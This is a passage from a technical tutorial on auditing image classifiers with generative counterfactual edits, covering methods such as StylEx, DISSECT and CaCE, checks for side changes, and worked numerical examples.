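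People can describe an edit with the same word and still leave it unclear which concept changed. The researchers named one attribute of the age classifier "Add/Remove Glasses". All six people who described a glasses edit mentioned glasses, but several wrote that the glasses became bigger, smaller or narrower. The animation alternated between two versions of the face, so "bigger" and "smaller" may describe the same change. But wearing glasses and the size of the glasses are different concepts, and a tester would need different edits to test each one.

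Six people also agreed on "teeth" for another face edit. None of the researchers' eight names for the age classifier's attributes mentions teeth, and the closest is "Lips Thickness & Position". Agreement among six people is also limited evidence, because if six out of six choose the same word, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of people who would choose it starts at 61%.

### The independent replication

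*Explaining in Style* lacked the training procedure and code needed to rerun it, according to *[Re] Explaining in Style*, an independent replication. The replicators wrote their own version in the PyTorch software library and trained it on three datasets at lower resolution. They also ran a study with 54 people and measured how often the edits changed the classifier's predictions.

The replicators' results supported the main claims. The attributes were distinct and could flip predictions, and people could identify them "to a certain degree". The replicators could not check the original percentages because their images were smaller and of poorer quality, and they describe the two sets of results as not directly comparable. The evidence that the method works is therefore stronger than the evidence for a particular figure, such as 98% recognition.

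They also found that images became less realistic as they changed more attributes. They measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which is higher when the features of generated and real images differ more. Some of the ten-channel flips in the original study may therefore have come from the classifier reacting to damaged images.

### Training factors to influence the output

AttFind searches a finished generator, but a tester can also build the search into the training. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, divide the latent code into factors α, which should influence the classifier, and factors β, which should represent everything else. They train a VAE to maximise

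I(α; Y) + λ · D

where Y is the classifier's output and D measures how closely the generated images match the real ones. I(α; Y) is the mutual information, which is zero if α and Y are independent and grows as α becomes more informative about Y. The weight λ sets how much realism counts. The method requires no labels, but it does require the classifier's gradients.

Mutual information normally measures only association, but here it also measures causation, because the model draws α and β independently and nothing else determines them. No third factor can affect both α and the classifier's output, so setting α by hand gives the same outputs as observing it. This holds for codes drawn at random, but codes inferred from real photographs may still be correlated. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling decisions.

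To choose the number of factors, they start with only β factors and add more until the image quality stops improving. They then convert β factors into α factors one at a time, raising λ as needed to keep the images realistic, until the α factors' influence on the classifier stops growing. For a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, this gave one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α turned 3s into 8s, while changing the β factors they illustrate altered features such as stroke slant and thickness without affecting the prediction.

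They also tested the method on a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, with two α factors and four β factors. Replacing an α factor with a random value made the classifier much less accurate. Doing the same to a β factor had almost no effect, so the training had separated relevant from irrelevant variation in these small images.

However, it does not necessarily separate the relevant cues from one another. The researchers prove that for a simple linear classifier and evenly spread data, the best single α factor points in the direction of the classifier's weights. Suppose images had only two properties, and the classifier gave eyebrow thickness twice the weight of lip colour. The learned factor would then change both, in a ratio of two to one. Each property's effect on the classifier's score is its weight times its change, which is 2 × 2 = 4 for the eyebrows and 1 × 1 = 1 for the lips.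 A person might call the factor "eyebrows", but a fifth of its effect on the score would come from the lips.

### Learning several distinct edits

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty that encourages the learned edits to differ from one another. Its generator takes an image, the index k of an edit, and a target score α, and must return a realistic version of the image that the classifier scores at α. Raising α in steps produces a series of images, which the paper calls a concept traversal. Setting α to the original image's score should reproduce that image.

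Without a further constraint, every k could learn the same change. The researchers therefore train another network, the disentangler, which takes an image before and after an edit and predicts k. The generator's loss rises when the disentangler is wrong, so each edit has to change the image in a recognisable way.

DISSECT was tested on classifiers with known cues. One was a smile classifier trained on CelebA photographs in which everyone who smiled had blond hair or bangs, and everyone else had dark hair and no bangs. DISSECT learned two edits, one that mainly made the hair blond and one that added bangs. The comparison method was Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, a GAN method that normally learns a single series of edits, adapted to learn several. Both of its edits made the same change. A separately trained network correctly identified the edit in 96% of cases for DISSECT and 15%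 for the comparison method.

In another test, the researchers drew more than 2,600 synthetic skin lesions and made surgical markings more common around melanomas. DISSECT produced edits for the markings as well as for jagged borders, asymmetry and uneven colour, the features that defined melanoma in this dataset.

The smile test was a favourable case because the researchers planted two cues and asked for two edits. A tester with an unfamiliar classifier would not know how many to request. The disentangler also rewards edits for being easy to tell apart, so an edit that always changed hair colour and skin tone together could still score well. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not test the edits on people, and they say the method is not guaranteed to find every bias or to produce only edits with a clear meaning.

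### Ranking channels by gradient

Le Coz and colleagues, whose workshop paper went online as a preprint in 2024, use a cheaper search. For each generated digit, they compute how fast the score of the correct class changes with each StyleSpace channel s_j:

∂C_i(G(s)) / ∂s_j

where i is the correct class. They average this slope over many digits and rank the channels by it. One backward pass through the classifier and generator gives the slopes for every channel, while AttFind has to decode two edited images per channel. The tester needs access to the classifier's internal workings, which AttFind does not require.

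A slope describes only the effect of a very small step. Probabilities change little near 0 and 1, so the slope can be tiny when a classifier is almost certain, even if a larger edit would flip its prediction. Slopes with opposite signs can also cancel in the average. When Le Coz and colleagues applied larger edits, they had to skip some highly ranked channels that had no effect on the classification. Bender and colleagues rank the entries of a sparse dictionary directly by prediction flips, which they verify on decoded images.

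The researchers looked at the results and then named the channels. Of the top ten, three added noise, three distorted the digit, three hid parts of it, and one made it fainter. They then started from an average digit of each class and changed one channel at a time until the score for the correct class fell to 0.50. For the digit 4, this mostly produced noisy or misshapen 4s. For the digit 3, it produced shapes turning into 8s, 1s and 5s. A lower score for 3 may be correct for such shapes, so a search for falling scores finds changes of class as well as classifier errors.

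### Asking dermatologists what changed

Almost anyone can name what changed in an image of a digit, but naming a change in a skin lesion requires expertise. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked two dermatologists to name the changes. The researchers tested five classifiers, including two from smartphone apps, that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. They used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs.

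For each classifier and image set, they trained a generator based on Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. It turned each image into two versions, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. They also changed how the method measures realism. The original method compares each edited image with real images that received the same prediction. If photographs of melanomas often contained ruler marks, the generator could add ruler marks even when the classifier ignored them. The new version compares edited images with all the real images, which removes the reward for adding such marks.

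The researchers first discarded pairs that did not produce the intended predictions or that contained visible artefacts. The dermatologists then reviewed the remaining pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which image the classifier had labelled malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described in their own words every difference they noticed, so they could report features that nobody had listed in advance.

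For every classifier, the most common difference was darker pigmentation in the lesion. It usually went with a malignant prediction, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images. ModelDerm is an academic classifier trained only on clinical photographs. The dermatologists also recorded differences outside the lesion, such as hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint across the whole picture. Some of these pushed different classifiers toward opposite predictions.

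The pink tint was easy to test without a generator. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and reran the classifiers. Pinker images lowered the malignancy score of DeepDerm, another academic classifier, and raised that of Scanoma, one of the apps. Both effects matched the direction of the dermatologists' reports. This is much stronger evidence than the reports alone, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. They could not test most of the other attributes this way, because no existing tool could reliably add an irregular pigment pattern, for example, without changing the rest of the image.

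The test also shows that how often dermatologists name an attribute is a poor measure of how much it affects a classifier. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for a classifier modelled on a competition winner, in 42% of its pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose output fell by 0.17. That frequency depends on the generator, the images and what the dermatologists notice, as well as on the classifier.

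Sometimes the researchers could name a difference accurately but not tell what caused it. In the clinical photographs, the second most common difference was darker skin around the lesion, which was associated with malignant predictions. This could reflect skin tone, lighting or camera settings, and the researchers say they cannot tell which from their images. They consider all of these explanations worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately. But a developer might need photographs of more people to address one and better control of exposure to address another.

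The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023 under a new title, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The details above come from the preprint.

### Using a panel to interpret the names

Lang and colleagues, several of whom helped develop StylEx, applied it to eight tasks using outer-eye photographs, retinal photographs, and chest X-rays. They changed each channel by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation and counted the images whose prediction changed by more than 0.15. They discarded channels that raised the prediction for some images and lowered it for others.

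A panel that included machine learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist then reviewed the most influential attributes. The specialist was an ophthalmologist for the eye photographs and a cardiothoracic radiologist for the X-rays. The specialist proposed what had changed in the picture, and the whole panel discussed why that change might help the classifier. Separating these steps is useful because people can describe a change correctly and still be wrong about why it matters. For example, the specialist may be right that an edit adds eye makeup, but the panel still has to ask why makeup would predict low haemoglobin. One possibility is that women are more likely both to wear it and to have low haemoglobin.

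Some attributes matched known medical signs, such as types of cataract and an enlarged heart. Others came from how the images were made, such as underexposure in chest X-rays, which was correlated with predictions of an abnormality. The panel also identified previously unknown retinal differences associated with self-reported sex. The researchers present these interpretations as hypotheses for further study and say that the method was not designed to infer causality. Lang and colleagues published the study in *eBioMedicine* in April 2024.

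This design explores what an attribute might mean more than the dermatology study does, but does less to test whether the name is reliable. It uses one specialist for each type of image, so there is no independent second description to compare. A tester could combine the designs by having several specialists describe the edits separately, without seeing the classifier's scores, and then having a panel discuss the reasons.

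### Why a shared name does not identify the cause

Suppose an edit lowers a classifier's score for "young" by 0.20, and all ten raters say it thickens the eyebrows. They may be right, but the edit could also roughen the skin slightly. If the classifier responds mainly to skin texture, the raters have agreed on a visible change that had little effect on the score.

More raters would not solve this, because they would all see the same prominent eyebrows. Instructions can make the problem worse. The StylEx study asked raters only for the most prominent change, so it could not record smaller ones. Workers in its matching task could also recognise an edit by the eyebrows, whether or not the eyebrows affected the classifier. Asking for every difference, as DeGrave and colleagues did, helps with visible changes, but finding changes too subtle for people to notice requires separately measuring what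 else the edit altered.

The name is best treated as a prediction to test. If thicker eyebrows caused the response, then thickening them in another way should lower the score by a similar amount. The tester could do this by retouching the eyebrows in 50 unedited reconstructions. An average response of −0.18 would be good evidence for the name, while −0.03 would mean that most of the original response probably came from something else. A new latent direction fitted to eyebrow labels would be quicker to apply to many faces, but it would be a weaker test if it used the same generator, which may also roughen the skin whenever it thickens the eyebrows.

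## Checking which other properties an edit changed

When Denton and colleagues moved faces along their "No Beard" direction, 11.8% of the "not smiling" predictions became "smiling". The heavy makeup direction changed 12.4% of them, but it sometimes changed beards too, so part of its effect may come from the change in beards. Before interpreting a response, a tester therefore has to look for side changes, which are changes to anything in the image other than the target concept.

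### Where side changes come from

One source of unintended changes is the generator's training data, in which makeup, beards and hair length are correlated. Denton and colleagues attribute this to social norms about gender, which influence how people combine these features. CelebA reflects the pattern and may exaggerate it. The researchers suggest training the generator on a larger and more varied set of faces than the classifier's.

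Labels that partly track another property can cause an edit to change that property too, even if the generator can draw the two separately. The "High Cheekbones" direction changed the mouth, although smiling was equally common among the faces with and without that label. This is possibly because the balancing used a yes-or-no label for smiling, which doesn't record how broadly people smile. If annotators noticed high cheekbones mainly on people with wide grins, a direction fitted to their labels would widen the mouth.

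Editing along a straight direction can also change other properties because the latent space is curved. Codes for faces that differ only in makeup may lie along a curve, and a straight step moves off it. The unwanted change then grows faster than the edit, as in the earlier example where doubling the step quadrupled the unwanted change, so a weaker edit causes less unwanted change relative to the change in makeup. If the direction itself points partly towards beardless faces, a weaker edit reduces both changes by about the same factor. Testing several strengths helps to distinguish these cases.

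*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows a smile edit from an older diffusion method that also changed the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender as the edit became stronger. The paper attributes this to the edit direction mixing several components, which a larger step amplifies.

Some editors also change more of the image than the tester asked for. He et al. measured this with the LPIPS distance and with the similarity score of a face-recognition network. Encoding and decoding faces without an edit gave an LPIPS distance of 0.17 and a similarity of 0.94. When MasaCtrl, one of the diffusion editors in their comparison, added a smile, the distance was 0.68 and the similarity 0.19, so the network barely matched the edited face to the original. Unrequested changes that differ from face to face mostly add noise to the classifier's average response, but a change that occurs in every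 edit, such as smoother skin, biases the average.

### What the disentanglement theorem rules out

A latent code is disentangled if each of its entries controls a single property. Many researchers have tried to train models that produce such codes using only unlabelled images, which would spare a tester from fitting directions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone cannot guarantee a disentangled code.

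The theorem concerns images made from two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d, so that p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). Infinitely many one-to-one functions f then make every entry of f(z) depend on every entry of z while giving f(z) exactly the same distribution as z.

Suppose an image depends only on makeup m and beard b, which are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Define two new numbers:

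u = (m + b) / √2 and v = (m − b) / √2

Like m and b, u and v are independent and standard normal. One generator could take m and b as its code, and another could take u and v, convert them to m and b, and draw the same picture. Both would produce the same images equally often, so a training method that sees only the images has no basis for preferring the first. But raising u by 1 in the second would add 0.71 units each of makeup and beard. This example uses a rotation, which leaves the standard normal distribution unchanged, but the proof also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as the uniform distribution.

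The theorem assumes independent factors, so even perfectly balanced photographs, without CelebA's correlation between makeup and beards, would not guarantee a disentangled code.

The theorem leaves two ways to find the right factors. A tester can use labels, as when fitting a makeup direction, or rely on inductive biases, which are preferences for some solutions over others that come from a model's design or training. These biases have to match the structure of the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem does not account for this structure, so some models may naturally settle on the right factors in practice. The clean single channels in StyleSpace therefore do not contradict the theorem.

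Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 VAEs, using every combination of six training methods, six settings for each method, 50 random starts and seven datasets of simple objects. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The experiment did not include modern face generators, but a tester should still check the properties that matter for the probe before accepting that a generator is "disentangled".

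### Attribute amplification

Training can also make a generator exaggerate attributes that an edit should leave alone. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) found this effect, which they call attribute amplification, in models that predict how a medical image would look if one fact about the patient were different. Developers often train these models with extra classifiers that check whether the edited image shows the intended attributes. Xia and colleagues trace the amplification to the use of hard labels, which are always 0 or 1, in this training.

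Suppose a chest X-ray shows mild signs of pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and a classifier gives effusion a probability of 0.7. The hard label is 1, so the standard training loss is −ln(0.7), or 0.36. If the generator draws the fluid more clearly while changing the patient's sex, the probability might rise to 0.99 and the loss would fall to 0.01. Training therefore favours exaggerating the disease, even though the edit is meant to change only sex. A tester who gave the two images to a disease classifier might conclude that it responds to sex.

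As a remedy, Xia and colleagues propose soft counterfactual fine-tuning, which replaces the hard labels with soft ones. If the target in this example were 0.7 instead of 1, the loss would be lowest at a probability of 0.7, so exaggerating the fluid would not reduce it further. On a large chest X-ray dataset, the method substantially reduced amplification, and the intended edits remained effective.

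Diffusion models can amplify attributes without any such training. Many use classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's noise predictions with and without a description of the image and exaggerates the difference. If the description is "smiling, young, female", stronger guidance exaggerates all three attributes, even if the edit changed only the smile. A tester who increases guidance to make a weak edit visible may therefore strengthen unintended changes too. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) proposes separate guidance strengths for different attributes. In tests on CelebA-HQ, this kept the edits to smiling, age and gender strong while substantially reducing unintended changes to the other attributes. Editing an image and then reversing the edit also came closer to restoring the original.

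### Scoring other properties with classifiers

The easiest check is to run other classifiers on the images before and after the edit. For a makeup edit, the tester might measure changes with classifiers for beards, hair length, age, glasses and smiling. Once these classifiers are available, scoring a thousand image pairs takes very little compute.

He and colleagues combine such scores into the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR):

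EPR = (average absolute change in the target score) / (average absolute change in the other scores)

To compute the denominator, the researchers average each non-target attribute's change over the images, then average the results over the attributes. They use logits rather than probabilities, and they add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

They developed the ratio to test CASL, which stands for Concept-Aligned Sparse Latents. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a diffusion model and learns which of its entries affect a named concept. It then edits an image by changing only the most relevant entry. The table compares CASL with the highest score among five other editing methods, using 32 CelebA-HQ photographs for each attribute:

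| Edited attribute | EPR without an edit | Best of the other methods | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Beards | 0.76 | 2.06 | 2.16 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

Even with CASL, editing the nose changed the average non-target score nearly as much as the nose score. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations across images, CASL's lead over the other methods is convincing only for smiles, because its scores then have standard errors of about 0.1 to 0.4 and its other leads are at most 0.13.

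The ratio without an edit is above zero because inversion and decoding alone change the scores, so the unedited reconstruction is the right baseline here too.

He and colleagues also varied the strength of the smile edit. When they changed one entry of the sparse autoencoder, the smile score and the other scores rose together and the ratio stayed nearly constant. When they changed several entries, the ratio fell as the edit grew stronger. They conclude that the additional entries affect other properties. Curvature could also contribute to the fall, and so could the smile score levelling off once the smile is obvious.

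A single ratio for all attributes can hide a large change in one non-target attribute. Suppose a makeup edit changes the makeup score by 2 logits, the beard score by 2 logits, and 38 other scores by 0.1 each. The average non-target change is about 0.15, so the EPR is above 13 and the edit looks excellent, even though it changes the beard score as much as the makeup score. The tester should report each attribute's change separately, with its sign, and divide it by the spread of that classifier's logits.

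Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, keep the attributes separate. Their method works as follows:

1. Encode an image and move its code against the gradient of one classifier, the base classifier, until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise.
2. Decode the image and run a second classifier on it.
3. Divide the change in the second classifier's score by the change in the base classifier's score.

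To check whether a makeup edit also changed beards, a tester can divide the change in a beard classifier's score by the change in a makeup classifier's score. If the makeup score rises by 0.6 and the beard score falls by 0.3, the relative change for beards is −0.5. A result near 1 means the two scores moved in the same direction by similar amounts. A result near 0 means the beard score barely moved compared with the makeup score, and a negative result means the scores moved in opposite directions. The ratio is unstable if the makeup score barely moves.

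To validate the method, Cohen and colleagues gave a smile classifier a known shortcut by adding 0.3 times the score of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to its score. On the face they show, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the altered one, where the eyebrows changed visibly.

Cohen and colleagues also compared the results with the correlations in CelebA's labels. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the labels, but the relative change between their classifiers was small. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated, but their relative change was large. Cohen and colleagues interpret a large value as a sign that two classifiers use the same features. However, the decoder may instead have changed two separate properties together, which would move both scores even if the classifiers shared no features. A tester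 checking whether an edit changed other properties is looking for this second case, and has to look at the images to distinguish it from the first.

### When the measuring classifier shares the fault

A classifier can miss a side change if it learned the same correlations as the generator. Suppose that long hair and makeup often occur together in the training photographs, and that a hair-length classifier has learned to use both:

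hair-length score = hair length + 0.5 × makeup

If an edit adds one unit of makeup and shortens the hair by half a unit, the hair-length score changes by −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0. The classifier misses the shorter hair because its hair-length score also rises by 0.5 for each unit of makeup. Conversely, an edit that adds one unit of makeup and leaves the hair alone would raise the score by 0.5, as if the hair had become longer.

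Using many classifiers does not solve this if they all have the same weakness. The 40 face classifiers that Cohen and colleagues used were trained on CelebA and differ only in the weights of their last layer. If the shared layers do not distinguish long hair from makeup, none of the 40 classifiers can.

Before trusting a measuring classifier, a tester should run it on real photographs in which the correlated properties don't occur together, such as photographs of people with long hair and no makeup, or short hair and heavy makeup. Cohen and colleagues balanced their test photographs when they compared training methods, with a quarter in each combination of blond or non-blond hair and male or non-male. Classifiers trained on different photographs, labeled by different annotators, are less likely to share the generator's correlations.

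The overall distance between the two images cannot replace separate scores. *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* notes that distance measures often favour edits that leave the image largely unchanged. In the comparison by He and colleagues, unedited reconstructions had the lowest LPIPS distance and the highest face similarity.

### Checking where the pixels changed

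The next check needs no classifier for each side property. It tests whether the changes are confined to the part of the picture that the edit was meant to alter. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, use it in explanation-driven counterfactual testing, a procedure for models that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. If a model mentions a red traffic light, for example, an image editor turns the light green and the researchers repeat the question. They first verify the edit:

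1. Find the target object with a detection model and outline it with a segmentation model. For an added object, use the edited image, and otherwise use the original.
2. Widen the outline slightly to allow for changes at the edge.
3. Align the two images, so that a small shift of the whole picture does not count as a change.
4. Mark each pixel as changed if its colour, edges or local structure differ by more than a set amount.
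5. Accept the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did.

If an edit fails, the system retries it once, and about a fifth of these retries succeed. Ding and colleagues exclude the remaining failures from scoring.

Two annotators judged whether each of 128 edits was valid. The automatic check agreed with them in 89.8% and 95.3% of cases, and they agreed with each other in 86.7%. High agreement was easy to reach because the annotators accepted most of the edits, at least 100 and 112 of the 128. A check that passed every edit would have agreed with them at least 78% and 88% of the time.

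The 30% limit is also too loose for a latent-edit probe. If lips and eyelids cover 5% of a portrait, a makeup edit could pass after changing a tenth of that area (0.5% of the picture) and more than a quarter of the picture outside it. This may be acceptable for a street scene where the editor slightly alters the road's texture. A tester studying faces would want a much lower limit, chosen by checking how many pixels change in edits that people consider clean.

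For a makeup edit, this check should detect longer hair and usually a missing beard, because most of the beard lies outside the makeup region. It cannot separate properties that affect the same pixels. Lipstick and a slight smile both change the lips, and foundation, wrinkles and skin texture all affect the cheeks. The "High Cheekbones" direction could pass if the tester drew the region around the middle and lower face, because that region would include the mouth. Properties such as age and lighting affect the whole face, so there is no small region to protect. The check also misses changes below the pixel threshold, such as faint smoothing of the skin, which might still affect a classifier.

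### Asking people what changed

Human raters cost more, but they can distinguish lipstick from a smile even though both change the lips. Denton and colleagues recommended using human raters to find out whether a bias lies in the classifier, the generator or the labels.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people check image edits in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, a study of multimodal models, which take both pictures and text as input. The models judged whether a picture was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home" and gave reasons. An image editor then weakened the evidence they had cited. Three annotators compared 180 original pictures with their edited versions and chose the more persuasive one. They reached no majority on five pairs. The edit had shifted persuasiveness in the intended direction in 131 of the other 175 pairs (74.9%) and failed to do so in the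 rest. The annotators also saw 20 control pairs with no meaningful difference and identified all of them correctly. They checked only whether the edits achieved their purpose, not whether they changed anything else.

To check for unintended changes, a tester can show raters one image at a time in random order and ask separately about makeup, beard, hair length and smile. The raters should not know which images were edited or what the edit was meant to do. If they were asked only about makeup, they would pay less attention to the beard. The tester should also show some unedited faces twice to measure how much ratings vary when nothing has changed.

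Asking five raters four questions about both versions of 200 faces takes 8,000 answers, which would cost $96 at the 1.2 US cents per answer that Balakrishnan and colleagues paid. If the raters found no change to the beard in any of the 200 faces, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of affected faces would run from 0% to 1.9%. If they found changes, the tester could build a cleaner edit or use the ratings to adjust the result. Raters may overlook a faint change in skin texture, as could the people who named edits in the StylEx study, so the ratings complement the classifier scores and pixel comparisons.

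### Control edits

Control edits show how much a model responds to any disturbance of the image. Lee and colleagues edited the evidence a model had cited and compared these edits with two kinds of control. For random edits, the editing model received neither the first model's reasons nor the message. Irrelevant edits visibly changed the picture but were meant to leave it equally persuasive.

The researchers scored each edit by comparing the probability P that the model gave to its original answer before and after the edit:

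Δ = log P(original answer, original image) − log P(original answer, edited image)

An edit counts as 1 if Δ is above zero, meaning that the model became less confident in its answer, and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity is the percentage of edits that count as 1. Four models, each with three kinds of training, gave twelve results. The table shows three of them and the overall average:

| Model and training | Targeted edits | Random edits | Irrelevant edits |
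|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further training | 82.1% | 52.2% | 53.1% |
| Gemma, no further training | 63.5% | 57.2% | 54.3% |
| Phi, trained on final answers | 53.8% | 16.3% | 46.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 66.7% | 46.1% | 49.1% |

The score uses only the sign of Δ, so a shift of 0.001 counts as much as a shift of 2. If an edit has no targeted effect but shifts the probability slightly, up or down with equal chance, Δ will be positive about half the time, and the score will be near 50% however small the shifts are. The average of 66.7% therefore doesn't show that the cited evidence mattered in two thirds of cases.

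A rough calculation gives a better idea of the effect. Suppose that a share q of the targeted edits always lower the model's confidence, and that the rest behave like irrelevant edits. Then

0.667 = q + (1 − q) × 0.491

and q is about 0.35. Using the random edits gives 0.38. On these assumptions, the targeted effect appears in a little over a third of cases. The true share could be higher for edits that worked, since a quarter of those the annotators checked did not.

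The baseline can differ from 50%. It falls if many edits leave the probability exactly the same, since a Δ of zero counts as 0, and it rises if most edits damage the picture and make the model less certain. For the Phi model in the table, random edits scored 16.3% and irrelevant edits 46.4%. The targeted score of 53.8% is far above the first control but only slightly above the second, so it is safer to report both.

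Lee and colleagues also counted only targeted edits with a Δ above 0.1, meaning the probability fell by at least about 10%. This lowered sensitivity by no more than 3.5 percentage points, so tiny changes do not explain most of the score. The controls are still needed, because random edits can also cause large changes. They should use the same editor as the targeted edits, because the choice of editor can affect the score. One Gemma model's targeted score rose from 56.4% to 67.3% when the researchers changed editors.

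The same problem arises in a latent-edit probe if the tester reports only how often the smile score rose. The mean response takes the size of each change into account, and random shifts tend to cancel out in it. It still needs a control, because damage to the image may push most scores in the same direction. A tester can draw 99 random directions, scale each to change the decoded images as much as the makeup edit does (measured by LPIPS), and apply each one separately to the same starting codes. If makeup were no different from a random direction, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest response.

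Random controls do not detect entanglement. If a makeup direction also captures the correlation between wearing makeup and not having a beard, it can remove beards more consistently than a random direction is likely to. The makeup edit could then produce a larger response than all 99 controls even if the classifier responds only to beards.

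## Separating the concept's effect from other changes

If a makeup edit also opens the mouth, the tester can either build an edit that changes the makeup without opening the mouth or work out how much of the classifier's response came from each change. The second option requires a definition of makeup's effect that does not depend on any particular edit.

### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect by comparing two interventions. Imagine controlling the process that produces a set of images. Set a concept C to "present" in every image, leave everything else as it would have been, and average the classifier's output. Then set C to "absent" and average again. The Causal Concept Effect is the difference:

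CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is the image and f is the classifier. The do notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that someone sets the value of C, as opposed to picking out images in which C already has that value. Picking out images gives a different quantity, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp:

ConExp(C, f) = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

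Each picture in one of their datasets shows a single coloured bar, and the classifier has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Suppose the two orientations are equally common, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones are red, and the rest are green. A classifier that is always right and ignores colour will label 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars "horizontal", so ConExp is 0.2. But repainting a bar never changes its label, so the CaCE is 0.

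A probe's mean response equals the CaCE if the edit takes makeup from absent to present and changes nothing else that the classifier uses. The CaCE also depends on how the images are made. Pasting a cut-out bicycle into street photographs could give a different effect from photographing streets with bicycles in them. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail for concepts that exclude each other.

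### An estimator tested against known effects

Goyal and colleagues estimate the CaCE in two ways, both using a conditional VAE whose encoder and decoder receive concept and class labels along with their usual inputs. For the decoder-only estimate, they decode a random code twice, with the concept switched on and then off, and take the difference between the classifier's outputs. For the encoder–decoder estimate, they encode a real image, decode it with the concept label flipped, and compare the result with the original image.

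In some tests, the researchers could make the exact counterfactual picture, for example by repainting a bar, so they knew the true effect. In another test, they pasted the same cut-out object at the same place in photographs of bathrooms and showers, two classes that are easy to confuse. The percentages below show how often the concept appeared in each class of the classifier's training images.

| Concept and its frequency in the two classes | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder–decoder | ConExp | TCAV |
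|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red bar, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The decoder-only estimate is within 0.05 of the true effect in every row, while ConExp is always too high. The encoder–decoder estimate is often half the true effect or less. This may be because it compares a decoded image with an original photograph, so reconstruction errors become part of the estimate.

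The TCAV scores are on a different scale, because they measure how consistent a concept's influence is, not how large. Still, a tester who saw a score of 0.76 for red would probably conclude that the classifier uses colour, when it actually ignores colour.

The true effect wasn't known for real faces, so Goyal and colleagues used edits from another generator, StarGAN, as a stand-in when they tested how blond hair affects a gender classifier. In the training set where 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blond, StarGAN gave an effect of 0.52, the decoder-only method 0.59 and ConExp 0.75. The agreement between the generators is encouraging, but both could make the same unintended changes to the faces.

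They also suggest two checks for cases where the true effect is unknown. The estimated effect of the class label on its own score should be large, and the estimated effect of a label assigned at random should be close to zero. On coloured handwritten digits, the estimate was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2 for the class label and 0.003 for the random label. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are substantially wrong, but they could still be wrong if they pass both.

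The tests with bars and pasted objects are also easier than testing makeup, because in those tests the concept was correlated only with the class, and the VAE received the class as a label. A makeup edit may also change whether the face has a beard or an open mouth, and the generator has no labels for these features.

### Solving for two effects with two edits

A tester who cannot find a clean edit can sometimes combine imperfect ones. Suppose that raters score makeup and mouth opening from 0 to 1 before and after each edit. If the changes are small enough for the classifier to be roughly linear, then

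response = b₁ × (change in makeup) + b₂ × (change in mouth opening)

where b₁ and b₂ are the effects of one full unit of each property. In this invented example, two makeup edits give the following results:

| | Change in makeup | Change in mouth opening | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.100 |
| Edit B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.035 |

Edit B does not change the mouth, so b₁ = 0.035 / 0.7 = 0.05. Makeup therefore accounts for 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 of the response to edit A. The remaining 0.06 comes from the mouth, so b₂ = 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.20. Although edit A was meant to change makeup, the mouth accounts for 60% of the response.

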